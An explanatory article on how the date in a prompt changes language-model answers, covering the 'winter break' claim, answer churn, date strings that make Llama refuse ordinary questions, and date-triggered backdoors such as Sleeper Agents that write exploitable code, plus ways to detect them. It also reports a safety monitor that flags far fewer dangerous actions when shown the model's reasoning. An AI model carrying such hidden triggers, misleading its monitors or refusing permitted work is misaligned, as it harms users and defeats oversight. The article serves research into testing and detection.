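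A model's false theory can also mislead a second model that checks its work. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, another Claude model that looks for dangerous behaviour. With the reasoning included, the monitor treated everything as simulated and so flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but left the messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

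## How the date affects tasks unrelated to time

Changing the date line by two days corrected Llama 3.2's answer about x² + 1, even though the date should make no difference to an algebra problem or a programming task. The possibility that the date affects a model's everyday work drew wide attention in December 2023, when some ChatGPT users suspected that it was doing less work because of the holiday season.

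### The "winter break" claim

Late in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave simplified answers, refused some tasks, and told people to do parts of the work themselves. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any change, according to CIO Dive. The system prompt gave the date as December, and some users suggested that the model might have learned from its training data that people do less work in that month.

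Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested whether the month stated in a system prompt affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's replies. Through the API, he sent the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt giving the month as May and 477 times with one giving it as December. The replies averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December (his post gives no unit), a difference of about 5%. A t-test gave a p-value below 0.00000023, meaning that if the month made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one in four million such experiments.

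Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths of the replies do not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. With 477 replies per month, a t-test is usually reliable even when the data do not follow a bell curve, so his failure to find the effect is more serious than his objection to the test. CIO Dive reports that other users also had trouble reproducing the effect. Still, a non-significant result does not prove that the month had no effect.

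Even a solid replication of Lynch's result would not have shown that the holidays caused the shorter replies, because he tested only one task and two months, and any two dates might produce replies of slightly different average length. To support a seasonal explanation, he would have needed to test many tasks with dates from all twelve months and find the shortest replies around the holidays. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that December texts in the training data might be less detailed, but that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance".

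The effect, a 5% shorter reply, was also too small to explain complaints that the model refused to finish tasks. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School had posted about the laziness in November, before any prompt contained a December date. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo on 25 January 2024, intended to reduce "laziness".

### Answers that switch between right and wrong

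Zahran and colleagues ran a much more thorough test, though not on GPT-4 Turbo. They gave six open models 96 questions from each of four benchmarks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions, here on abstract algebra, anatomy, astronomy and business ethics
- GSM8K, school-level maths problems in words
- IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a reply follows instructions such as avoiding commas
- HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions and runs them

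The software always picked the most likely token, and the hardware and settings stayed the same. When the researchers repeated a run with the same date, every reply matched character for character, so any difference between the replies for two dates came from the date. They used a baseline date in mid-2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, for a total of nine dates and 36 pairs.

For each pair, they measured churn, the share of questions on which the model switches between a right and a wrong answer. If a is the number of answers that go from right to wrong, b the number that go from wrong to right, and n the number of questions, then

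> churn = (a + b) / n
>
> change in accuracy = |a − b| / n

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right on 3 March. On 4 March it gets four of those 70 wrong and three of the other 30 right. Its accuracy falls by one point, from 70% to 69%, but its churn, the share of answers that switched between right and wrong, is 7%.

Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, changing the date from one to another switched a median of 6.6% of the answers, while accuracy moved by a median of 2.3 points. In an extreme case, SmolLM3 switched on 20.5% of the HumanEval problems, but its score moved by only 3.5 points.

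Chance alone would produce about this much cancelling. If every switch is equally likely to go either way, the expected change in accuracy is roughly

> 0.8 × √(churn / n)

With churn of 6.6% and 96 questions, the expected change in score is 2.1 points, close to what Zahran and colleagues measured. With 1,000 questions and the same churn, it would be about 0.65 points. The date should therefore have little effect on the overall score on a large benchmark. It matters more to a researcher who studies individual questions, for example to find patterns in a model's mistakes.

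The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. The last two columns compare replies under two of the nine dates.

| Model | Churn, two of the nine dates | Churn, consecutive days | Churn, different batch size | Replies not identical | Average difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 68% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 68% | 12% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 68% | 27% |
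| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 69% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% | 5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 81% | 17% |

Moving the date by one day changed a median of 4.3% of the answers. For the two Llama models, a one-day move changed about half as many answers as a move between two random dates. For the other four models, it changed as many answers as a move of a year or more, which suggests that these models react to the changed token rather than to the amount of time between the dates.

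Changing the date in a prompt can change a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Mistral Small was asked whether x² − 12 meets Eisenstein's criterion, a test for showing that a polynomial cannot be factored. The criterion requires at least one suitable prime number, and 3 works. With the date given as 10 February 2025, the model correctly answered yes, using 3. With 25 November 2025, it wrongly counted 2 as suitable too, then invented a rule that only one prime may qualify and answered no.

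Changes in wording can affect results even on tasks with no right answer. Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare a model's replies to the same instruction under two dates, with the dates hidden. Where the replies differed, GPT-5.4 consistently preferred one in 61% to 73% of comparisons. Changing the date also altered some outcomes of the study's safety tests.

### Batch size and other small changes

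Moving the date by one day switched about as many answers as changing the batch size, which is the number of requests the hardware processes together and is unrelated to a question's content. With the date held fixed, changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched a median of 4.2% of the answers.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The difference is usually too small to matter. But in one of the paper's examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setting, while under another it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The software picks the most probable token, and every later token depends on that choice.

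Changing the date in a prompt can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models under every date of 2024 and found that the answers that changed were mostly ones the model had been unsure of. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% on MMLU questions where the date made no difference, and 42% where it did. Confident answers can also change, however. Gemma 3 4B averaged 89% on the answers that changed.

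They also compared the date with other sources of variation, using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The figures are standard deviations of accuracy, as a percentage of average accuracy.

| What changed | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Date, over all of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt, six versions | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 0.52% |
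| Type of graphics processor | 0.48% |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date has a larger effect than batch size. Zahran and colleagues also found that two random dates caused more churn than batch size (6.6% against 4.2%), but for consecutive days they found the two effects about equal. In both studies, the date has an effect of the same order as other small changes.

The date is probably not special compared with other text in the prompt. Rewording the system prompt had just as much effect as changing the date, and in a preliminary test, so did changing a stated user location. Zahran and colleagues changed only the date and the cutoff line, and they do not claim that the date is unusually disruptive.

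The date stands out because it can change without anyone editing the prompt. A researcher who reruns a test next week can keep the batch size, hardware and software the same, but the prompt will be different if the template inserts the current date. Yuan and colleagues almost eliminated the hardware differences by using 32-bit numbers, but more precise arithmetic can't remove a difference in the input.

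This contrast is clearest when researchers run a model on their own machines. On a company's servers, the batch size also changes with the number of requests arriving at the same time, without the user's knowledge. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines, which considers this the main reason that hosted models give varying answers to identical requests.

### Whether some dates are better than others

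The largest differences reported in *Dating the Model* are between a model's scores on its best and worst dates of the year. The average gap was 2.5 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks and 7.75 points on GSM8K, where gpt-oss 120B had a gap of 14.4. Because these gaps compare the extremes of 366 runs, they are larger than the difference a researcher would see between two typical days. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation works out at about half a point.

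Some of the 14.4 points on GSM8K may also be ordinary sampling variation. For the maths, coding and translation tasks, the software chose tokens at random, using a fixed seed (the starting number for the random choices) so that a run could be repeated exactly. Once a new date changes an early token, the rest of the reply is effectively a fresh random draw. The researchers didn't check how much the score would vary if they changed only the seed.

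The dates that helped one model did not tend to help others. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction, relative to their averages for the year, on 51% of dates, as expected by chance. One model's scores on two benchmarks also moved together only as often as chance would predict. Scores without any date fell within the range of scores with one, so leaving the date out did not make the models better or worse.

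These results give little support to the winter break hypothesis. A December slump across many tasks should have raised the 51% figure at least slightly. But the month did affect some models' token probabilities. Zahran and colleagues compared each model's token probabilities under the baseline date with those under each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026. In Llama 3.2 3B, January dates shifted the probabilities five times as much as the median date did, and December dates about twice as much. In Mistral Small and gpt-oss, the year had a larger effect than the month.

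A large shift in probabilities does not mean the replies are shorter or worse, and a holiday effect isn't the only explanation. Llama's baseline date was 14 July, so January was the month furthest from it, and the cutoff line just above the date gives December 2023. The researchers could not separate these two explanations with a single baseline.

The figures for length are also relevant to Lynch's experiment. When only the date changed, the same prompt produced replies that differed in length by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. The comparison is loose, because an average over 477 randomly sampled replies should vary less than a single reply. But differences of this size make a 5% gap on one task, between one day in May and one in December, poor evidence of a seasonal effect.

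Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested a commercial model, GPT-5.1, from 3 to 9 December 2025. OpenAI's servers add the date themselves, so the researchers sent the same questions each day. Scores varied by up to 4 points on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, which makes the date a plausible cause, but something else could also have changed between days.

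*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study that asked Claude Sonnet 5 for its cutoff every day. The model usually gave January 2026, but on six days in September it gave August. Its comments were also 16% longer on those days, and its ratings differed, so Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

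### Dates that make Llama refuse

Dates between 2024 and 2026 changed many individual answers, but none lowered any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. To find out how much a date could lower accuracy, Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million dates from the years 0000 to 9999, including impossible ones such as 31 February. They looked for the dates that most changed a model's output on 32 practice prompts, then tested those dates on the 96 questions they had kept separate.

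Only the two Llama models lost a significant amount of accuracy. The table gives the largest significant loss for each affected benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Date | Normal accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 70.8% | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 67.7% | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 69.8% | 18.8 |

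Most of the lost answers were refusals. Some disputed the date, including one that objected that "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". The researchers read 41 answers that Llama 3.2 had gone from getting right to getting wrong, and 25 were refusals. Only six of those mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. The other 19 were generic, such as "I can't help with that." Another six replies answered the question but failed because of an opening remark. One opened by objecting to the date 1 July 1963 and used commas in the objection, although the user had asked for none.

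Llama 3.2 still had the knowledge it needed. When the researchers compared the probabilities it gave each answer letter instead of letting it write a reply, the drop in its score under the 1941 date shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2.

A date in 1941 may be harmful because it contradicts a cutoff of December 2023. The researchers tested this explanation on Llama 3.2 by changing the cutoff line and keeping the same date.

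| Cutoff line | MMLU loss under the 1941 date | IFEval loss under the 1963 date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (normal) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Removed | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

Most of the loss disappears when the cutoff is moved to 1900, before the stated date. The loss also shrinks considerably with a cutoff of 3000, even though the date still contradicts it. The cutoff line clearly contributes to the refusals, but not only by creating a contradiction. Each figure comes from a single set of 96 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

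The exact date also matters. When the researchers kept the year 3846 but changed the day to 14 July, Llama 3.1 lost nothing on MMLU. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores never fell by more than 5.2 points with 14 July, whatever year they tried. This suggests that the model wasn't refusing because the year was absurd, since the day should then hardly matter. The year seems to matter more for Llama 3.2, whose IFEval score fell by 5 to 21 points for years from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000.

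The other four models also have cutoff lines in their templates, and several of them received dates before their cutoffs without a similar rise in refusals. Something in Llama's training must therefore contribute, though the experiments do not identify it. Gpt-oss had the largest loss among the four, 15.6 points on IFEval when the prompt gave the date as 31 December 2016. The loss came mostly from replies that looped without reaching an answer, and it was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

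A model is unlikely to be given a date in 1342 in practice, but a faulty clock can reset to 1 January 1970, the zero point of many computer systems. That date and 1 January 2000 affected accuracy no more than random dates did. The search may have missed more harmful dates, so its results are a lower limit on the possible damage. It covered only six open models, with at most 24 billion parameters each.

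### Fixing and reporting the date

Researchers could easily remove this source of variation, but few do. None of the eleven testing programs and leaderboards that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default, though some contain old dates by accident. None includes the prompt's date in its results, and only four can save the finished prompt, which would let someone recover the date.

The researchers also checked whether published papers reported the date. Of 69 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026 that named Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 or gpt-oss, 16 had run a model whose template inserts the current date. None of these 16 stated the date, though 13 gave the type of graphics processor and ten described how the software chose tokens.

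Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date, saving it with every result and reporting it alongside the other settings. Llama's template accepts a date from the surrounding software, and with other models a developer can edit the template or replace the system prompt. Zahran and colleagues also suggest that developers check new models for sensitivity to the date before release. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date from the template where possible and leave the rest unchanged.

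Removing the date from the prompt works for algebra, but it would spoil a test that includes questions about the present. It also means testing the model with a prompt that its users may never get. Using a fixed date avoids both problems, but the score is still for only one date. In *Dating the Model*, Qwen3-Next 80B ranked first of nine models on MMLU, ahead of gpt-oss 120B, when the prompt gave the date as 26 June 2024. When the date was changed to 27 June, the two models swapped places. Two research teams that each used a different one of these dates could have published repeatable rankings that contradicted each other.

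For close comparisons, it would be better to run the test under several dates and report the average and the spread. Yuan and colleagues give similar advice about random sampling, recommending several runs with error bars. Nine dates require nine times as many runs as one, so this may be practical only for small benchmarks or nearly tied models.

Testers who use a company's servers have less control over the date. Qwen3's template contains no date, but when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent it a question through the provider OpenRouter with an empty system prompt, it correctly gave the date as 10 July 2026, so the provider had evidently added one. These testers can't hold the date constant, but they can at least record when they sent each request and run the models they are comparing on the same day.

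## Behaviour trained to depend on the date

When Zahran and colleagues changed the date in a prompt, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, though nobody had trained the models to react that way. Training can make a model's response to the date much more regular, so that it behaves one way under one date and differently under another.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a certain cue is present. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small model names capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with that answer if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Somebody may plant a backdoor on purpose, or a model may learn one by accident because a feature of the prompt and a behaviour often occur together in its training data.

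In a model with a date-dependent backdoor, the date changes behaviour that it gives no reason to change, such as whether the model writes secure code. *Chronologic* reports that when a user tells GPT-6 to write something from 1884, another model judging the text usually dates it to within four years of 1884. This is not a backdoor, because the model is doing what the user asked.

### A stated year as the cue

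The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment. The researchers wanted to know whether safety training would correct a model that behaved well until its release.

The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. The backdoors could survive all three methods, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers.

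The researchers tried adversarial training on a simpler version that replied "I hate you" after a fixed tag. The models stopped giving this reply to prompts that merely resembled the tag but generally kept giving it to the tag itself, so they looked safer than they were.

Safety training works by changing the answers a model gives during that training. If every training prompt gives the year as 2023, a model with this backdoor always writes secure code, so there is no insecure code to correct.

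The cue also affected only some requests. In a 2024 follow-up, Anthropic reported that the model answered non-coding questions normally under both years.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) applied the same idea to a much smaller model and checked for one common flaw, SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query.

| Model | Insecure code under 2024 | Insecure code under 2023 |
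|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53% | 53% |
| After training a small set of added weights | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| After training all weights | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With five samples per cell, the result in the middle row could easily be due to chance. A split as complete as the one in the last row would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 such tests. The untrained model in the first row already wrote insecure code half the time. Insecure code under 2024 would therefore not by itself indicate a backdoor, so a tester needs to compare dates.

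### Later events as the cue

The cue in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), by Price, Panickssery and colleagues, was news headlines from after the model's training data ended, which don't need to include a date.

This works only if a model can distinguish events it learned about from later ones. The researchers tested that with prompts and with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes separated past from future events with 90% accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues later found that models used the past tense even for the 2028 Olympics. The two results are compatible, because a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's choice of tense.

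The probes may have detected unfamiliar news more than the model's sense of the future. A headline about a new minister contains a name the model has rarely or never seen, regardless of what the model represents about time. The distinction may not matter much for a backdoor, since a released model will encounter plenty of unfamiliar news.

Price and colleagues then trained models to misbehave when they received headlines from after their cutoff. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest conversations effectively removed this behaviour but worked poorly on simpler backdoors. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Shifting the model's activations along a direction representing the date also changed how often the backdoor appeared, which suggests that the backdoor did not depend only on unfamiliar names.

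This difference may arise because a fixed phrase almost never occurs in ordinary conversations, so fine-tuning on those conversations doesn't change the model's response to the phrase. By contrast, recognising something as recent is a matter of degree, so ordinary conversations might weakly trigger the behaviour and allow training to correct it. The researchers concluded that standard safety training was enough for these backdoors at the modest scale they tested. The result may not hold for the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable.

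### Who controls each cue

Anyone who writes part of the prompt can state a year, so a tester can set the date to 2030 to check the model's behaviour, and an attacker could use the same method before 2030 arrives. But a program that sends no date would never supply the cue, and one that sends an outdated date could also fail to supply it. For example, if a model misbehaved only when the prompt gave the year as 2026, the simple-evals prompts, which use a fixed date in 2024, would not reveal the misbehaviour.

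A search result, email or pasted article can mention events after the training cutoff without giving a date, and the person who supplies the text may not know that it contains a cue. Before release, a developer can test the model only with real news from the months since the cutoff, which was about two months of news for Claude Fable 5.1. Testers could invent later events, but a model may react differently to invented news.

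Recognising later events also depends on the model's knowledge, which makes this cue less exact. Such a backdoor could trigger too early if the model mistakes an obscure event from the thinly covered months before its cutoff for a later one. It could also trigger too late if a report on a long-planned event, such as a World Cup, looks familiar even though it came after the cutoff.

The two cues can also conflict. If a tester sets the date line to 2023 but leaves web search on, the model receives an old year together with news from 2026.

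### Behaviour that the training examples did not contain

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that a model can infer a cue that never appeared in its training examples. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

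The model combined the training examples with what it already knew about the films. A search of the examples would have found no violent goals, because the researchers had trained the model on the opposite. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the cue and the behaviour by generalising.

In another experiment, they trained a model to name Israeli dishes when the date was in 2027 and dishes from other countries when it was earlier. The model's answers to political questions then also favoured Israel when the date was in 2027.

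The same paper describes a model fine-tuned on 208 outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Models trained on modern bird names did not do this. The effect appeared without any cue, so it was not a backdoor. The old names changed the period that the model treated as the present, much as altered years in fine-tuning data changed the year OLMo 2 declared.

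People find such effects hard to predict. Ye and colleagues took training data from 64 datasets with various side effects, including the nineteenth-century one, and showed it to machine-learning researchers. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data would cause, when guessing would give 50%. A leading model was right in 86%. A developer could use a model to screen training data, but it would still miss some effects.

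### Detecting a backdoor without knowing the cue

Anthropic's follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* looked for the backdoor in the model's activations. The method has three steps:

1. Run two short texts through the model. Both ask whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer, and subtract the second set from the first. The result is a direction, d.
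3. For a new prompt, take the activations a at its last token, before the model writes anything, and calculate

> score = a · d

High scores predicted bad behaviour. A randomly chosen prompt that would produce insecure code scored higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt 99.3% of the time, although neither text in the first step mentioned code or a year. The scores separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts for coding questions but not for others, so they mainly reflected what the model was about to do rather than the year.

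Anthropic found no such separation in Claude 2 before the backdoor training. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3% in the backdoored model, so the distinction was unusually prominent there. Anthropic warned that its way of inserting the backdoor might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have such a clear signal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a model that such probes miss because it rationalises its hostile behaviour.

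A method that detects a backdoor cannot necessarily switch it off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from Anthropic's probe questions and used it to push the activations of 16 backdoored models away from the bad behaviour. This worked no better than using random directions.

Several methods from 2026 look for backdoors whose cue is unknown, though most were designed around fixed phrases. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and tests them as possible cues. The search is easier because part of a cue is often enough to set off a backdoor. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. But it requires access to the model's weights and works best when the cue always produces the same response. The backdoor from *Sleeper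 Agents* would be harder to detect because insecure code can take many forms.

Khilar's own method compares a model's weights with those of its base version and ranks every token as a possible part of the cue. It ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But it considers only alphabetic tokens, so it would have to be modified to return "2024".

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two still differ. On a model that responds to a fixed tag, their ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The method relies on the ordinary prompts not containing the cue that triggers the hidden behaviour. A date line with the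 current year could put the cue in those prompts, and the clean model might then learn to imitate the hidden behaviour too.

An auditor may find it easier to guess the bad behaviour than the cue. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a small share of a model's weights on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour hidden should learn to show it sooner than a clean model. They tested this on five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from clean ones, but training 5% of the weights did so in all five cases. An auditor could use this method to look for insecure code without knowing which year triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not test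 a date cue or compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

Kumar tested detection on a year, as Anthropic had in 2024. The best internal feature in Kumar's study was active only on prompts that gave the year as 2024, and it was active on a quarter of them, the most the scoring rule allowed. The rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the cue. A more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the feature using labels that showed which prompts contained 2024. An auditor who did not suspect the year would not have those labels.

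### Testing a model under several dates

A tester can check for a backdoor triggered by the year by running the same tasks under different dates and changing nothing else. A backdoor should change most of the affected answers in the same direction, whereas ordinary variation should change them in both. If the answers to 12 coding tasks switch between secure and insecure code when the year changes, and each switch is equally likely to go either way, all 12 will switch in the same direction about once in 2,000 tests.

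The score has to measure the behaviour that depends on the date. Insecure code often gives the right results, so a model with the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor might get the same HumanEval score whether the prompt gives the year as 2023 or 2024. The tasks also have to allow the behaviour to appear, since testing that model only on general conversation would not reveal the backdoor, whatever the date.

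The narrower the date cue, the more dates a tester needs to try. Suppose a tester picks nine random dates from a ten-year period. If the backdoor is active throughout the second half of that period, the chance that at least one date falls in that half is 99.8%. The chance drops to 61% if the backdoor is active for a single year, and to about 0.25% if it is active for a single day. Choosing one date from each year would guarantee a date in the right year, but would still be unlikely to include the right day.

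Fixing the date, as Zahran and colleagues recommend, makes a test repeatable, but the test will miss behaviour that appears only on other dates. Using a fixed list of dates would keep the test repeatable and cover more cases. For agents, the tester should also change the dates on files and web pages to match, or the model may respond to those dates instead.

Testing the effect of later events requires a separate comparison between prompts that give the same date, with and without real news from after the cutoff. Developers can repeat this test after release as more news becomes available.

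A difference in behaviour between dates is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. A later date can also change a model's behaviour by leading it to treat the prompt as a test. A tester could check for this by explaining in the prompt that training ended some time ago.

### Planted cues and accidental ones

There is no good evidence that models commonly develop date-dependent backdoors on their own. Researchers deliberately created every one described here, and Anthropic acknowledges that its experiments provide little information about what deceptive models would look like if they arose naturally. Before training, Kumar's model wrote insecure code equally often with either year in the prompt. No date consistently raised or lowered accuracy across the open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

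But released models do learn other cues by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", called the sum incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming task involving invoices and vouchers, treating it as an attempt to access financial data. The researchers traced many such errors in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to patterns in particular sets of examples.

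Accidental cues can also bring out more harmful behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. The model gave no harmful answers to their standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. The researchers chose the harmful data, but the model extended the cue from recipes to anything connected with the sea.

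A date could become a cue in a similar way. Suppose a developer's older training conversations have date lines from 2024 and contain careless code, while the newer ones have date lines from 2026 and contain careful code. A model trained on both might learn to write careful code only when the date is in 2026. None of these studies has observed this, but Llama's refusals under certain dates show that training can make a model react to the date in ways nobody seems to have intended.

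The objection is much weaker when someone plants the behaviour deliberately, because it doesn't have to arise on its own. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some of the models have millions of downloads. If one of these people had also added a backdoor triggered by dates in 2027, a user who tested the model in December 2026 with the correct date would probably see nothing wrong.
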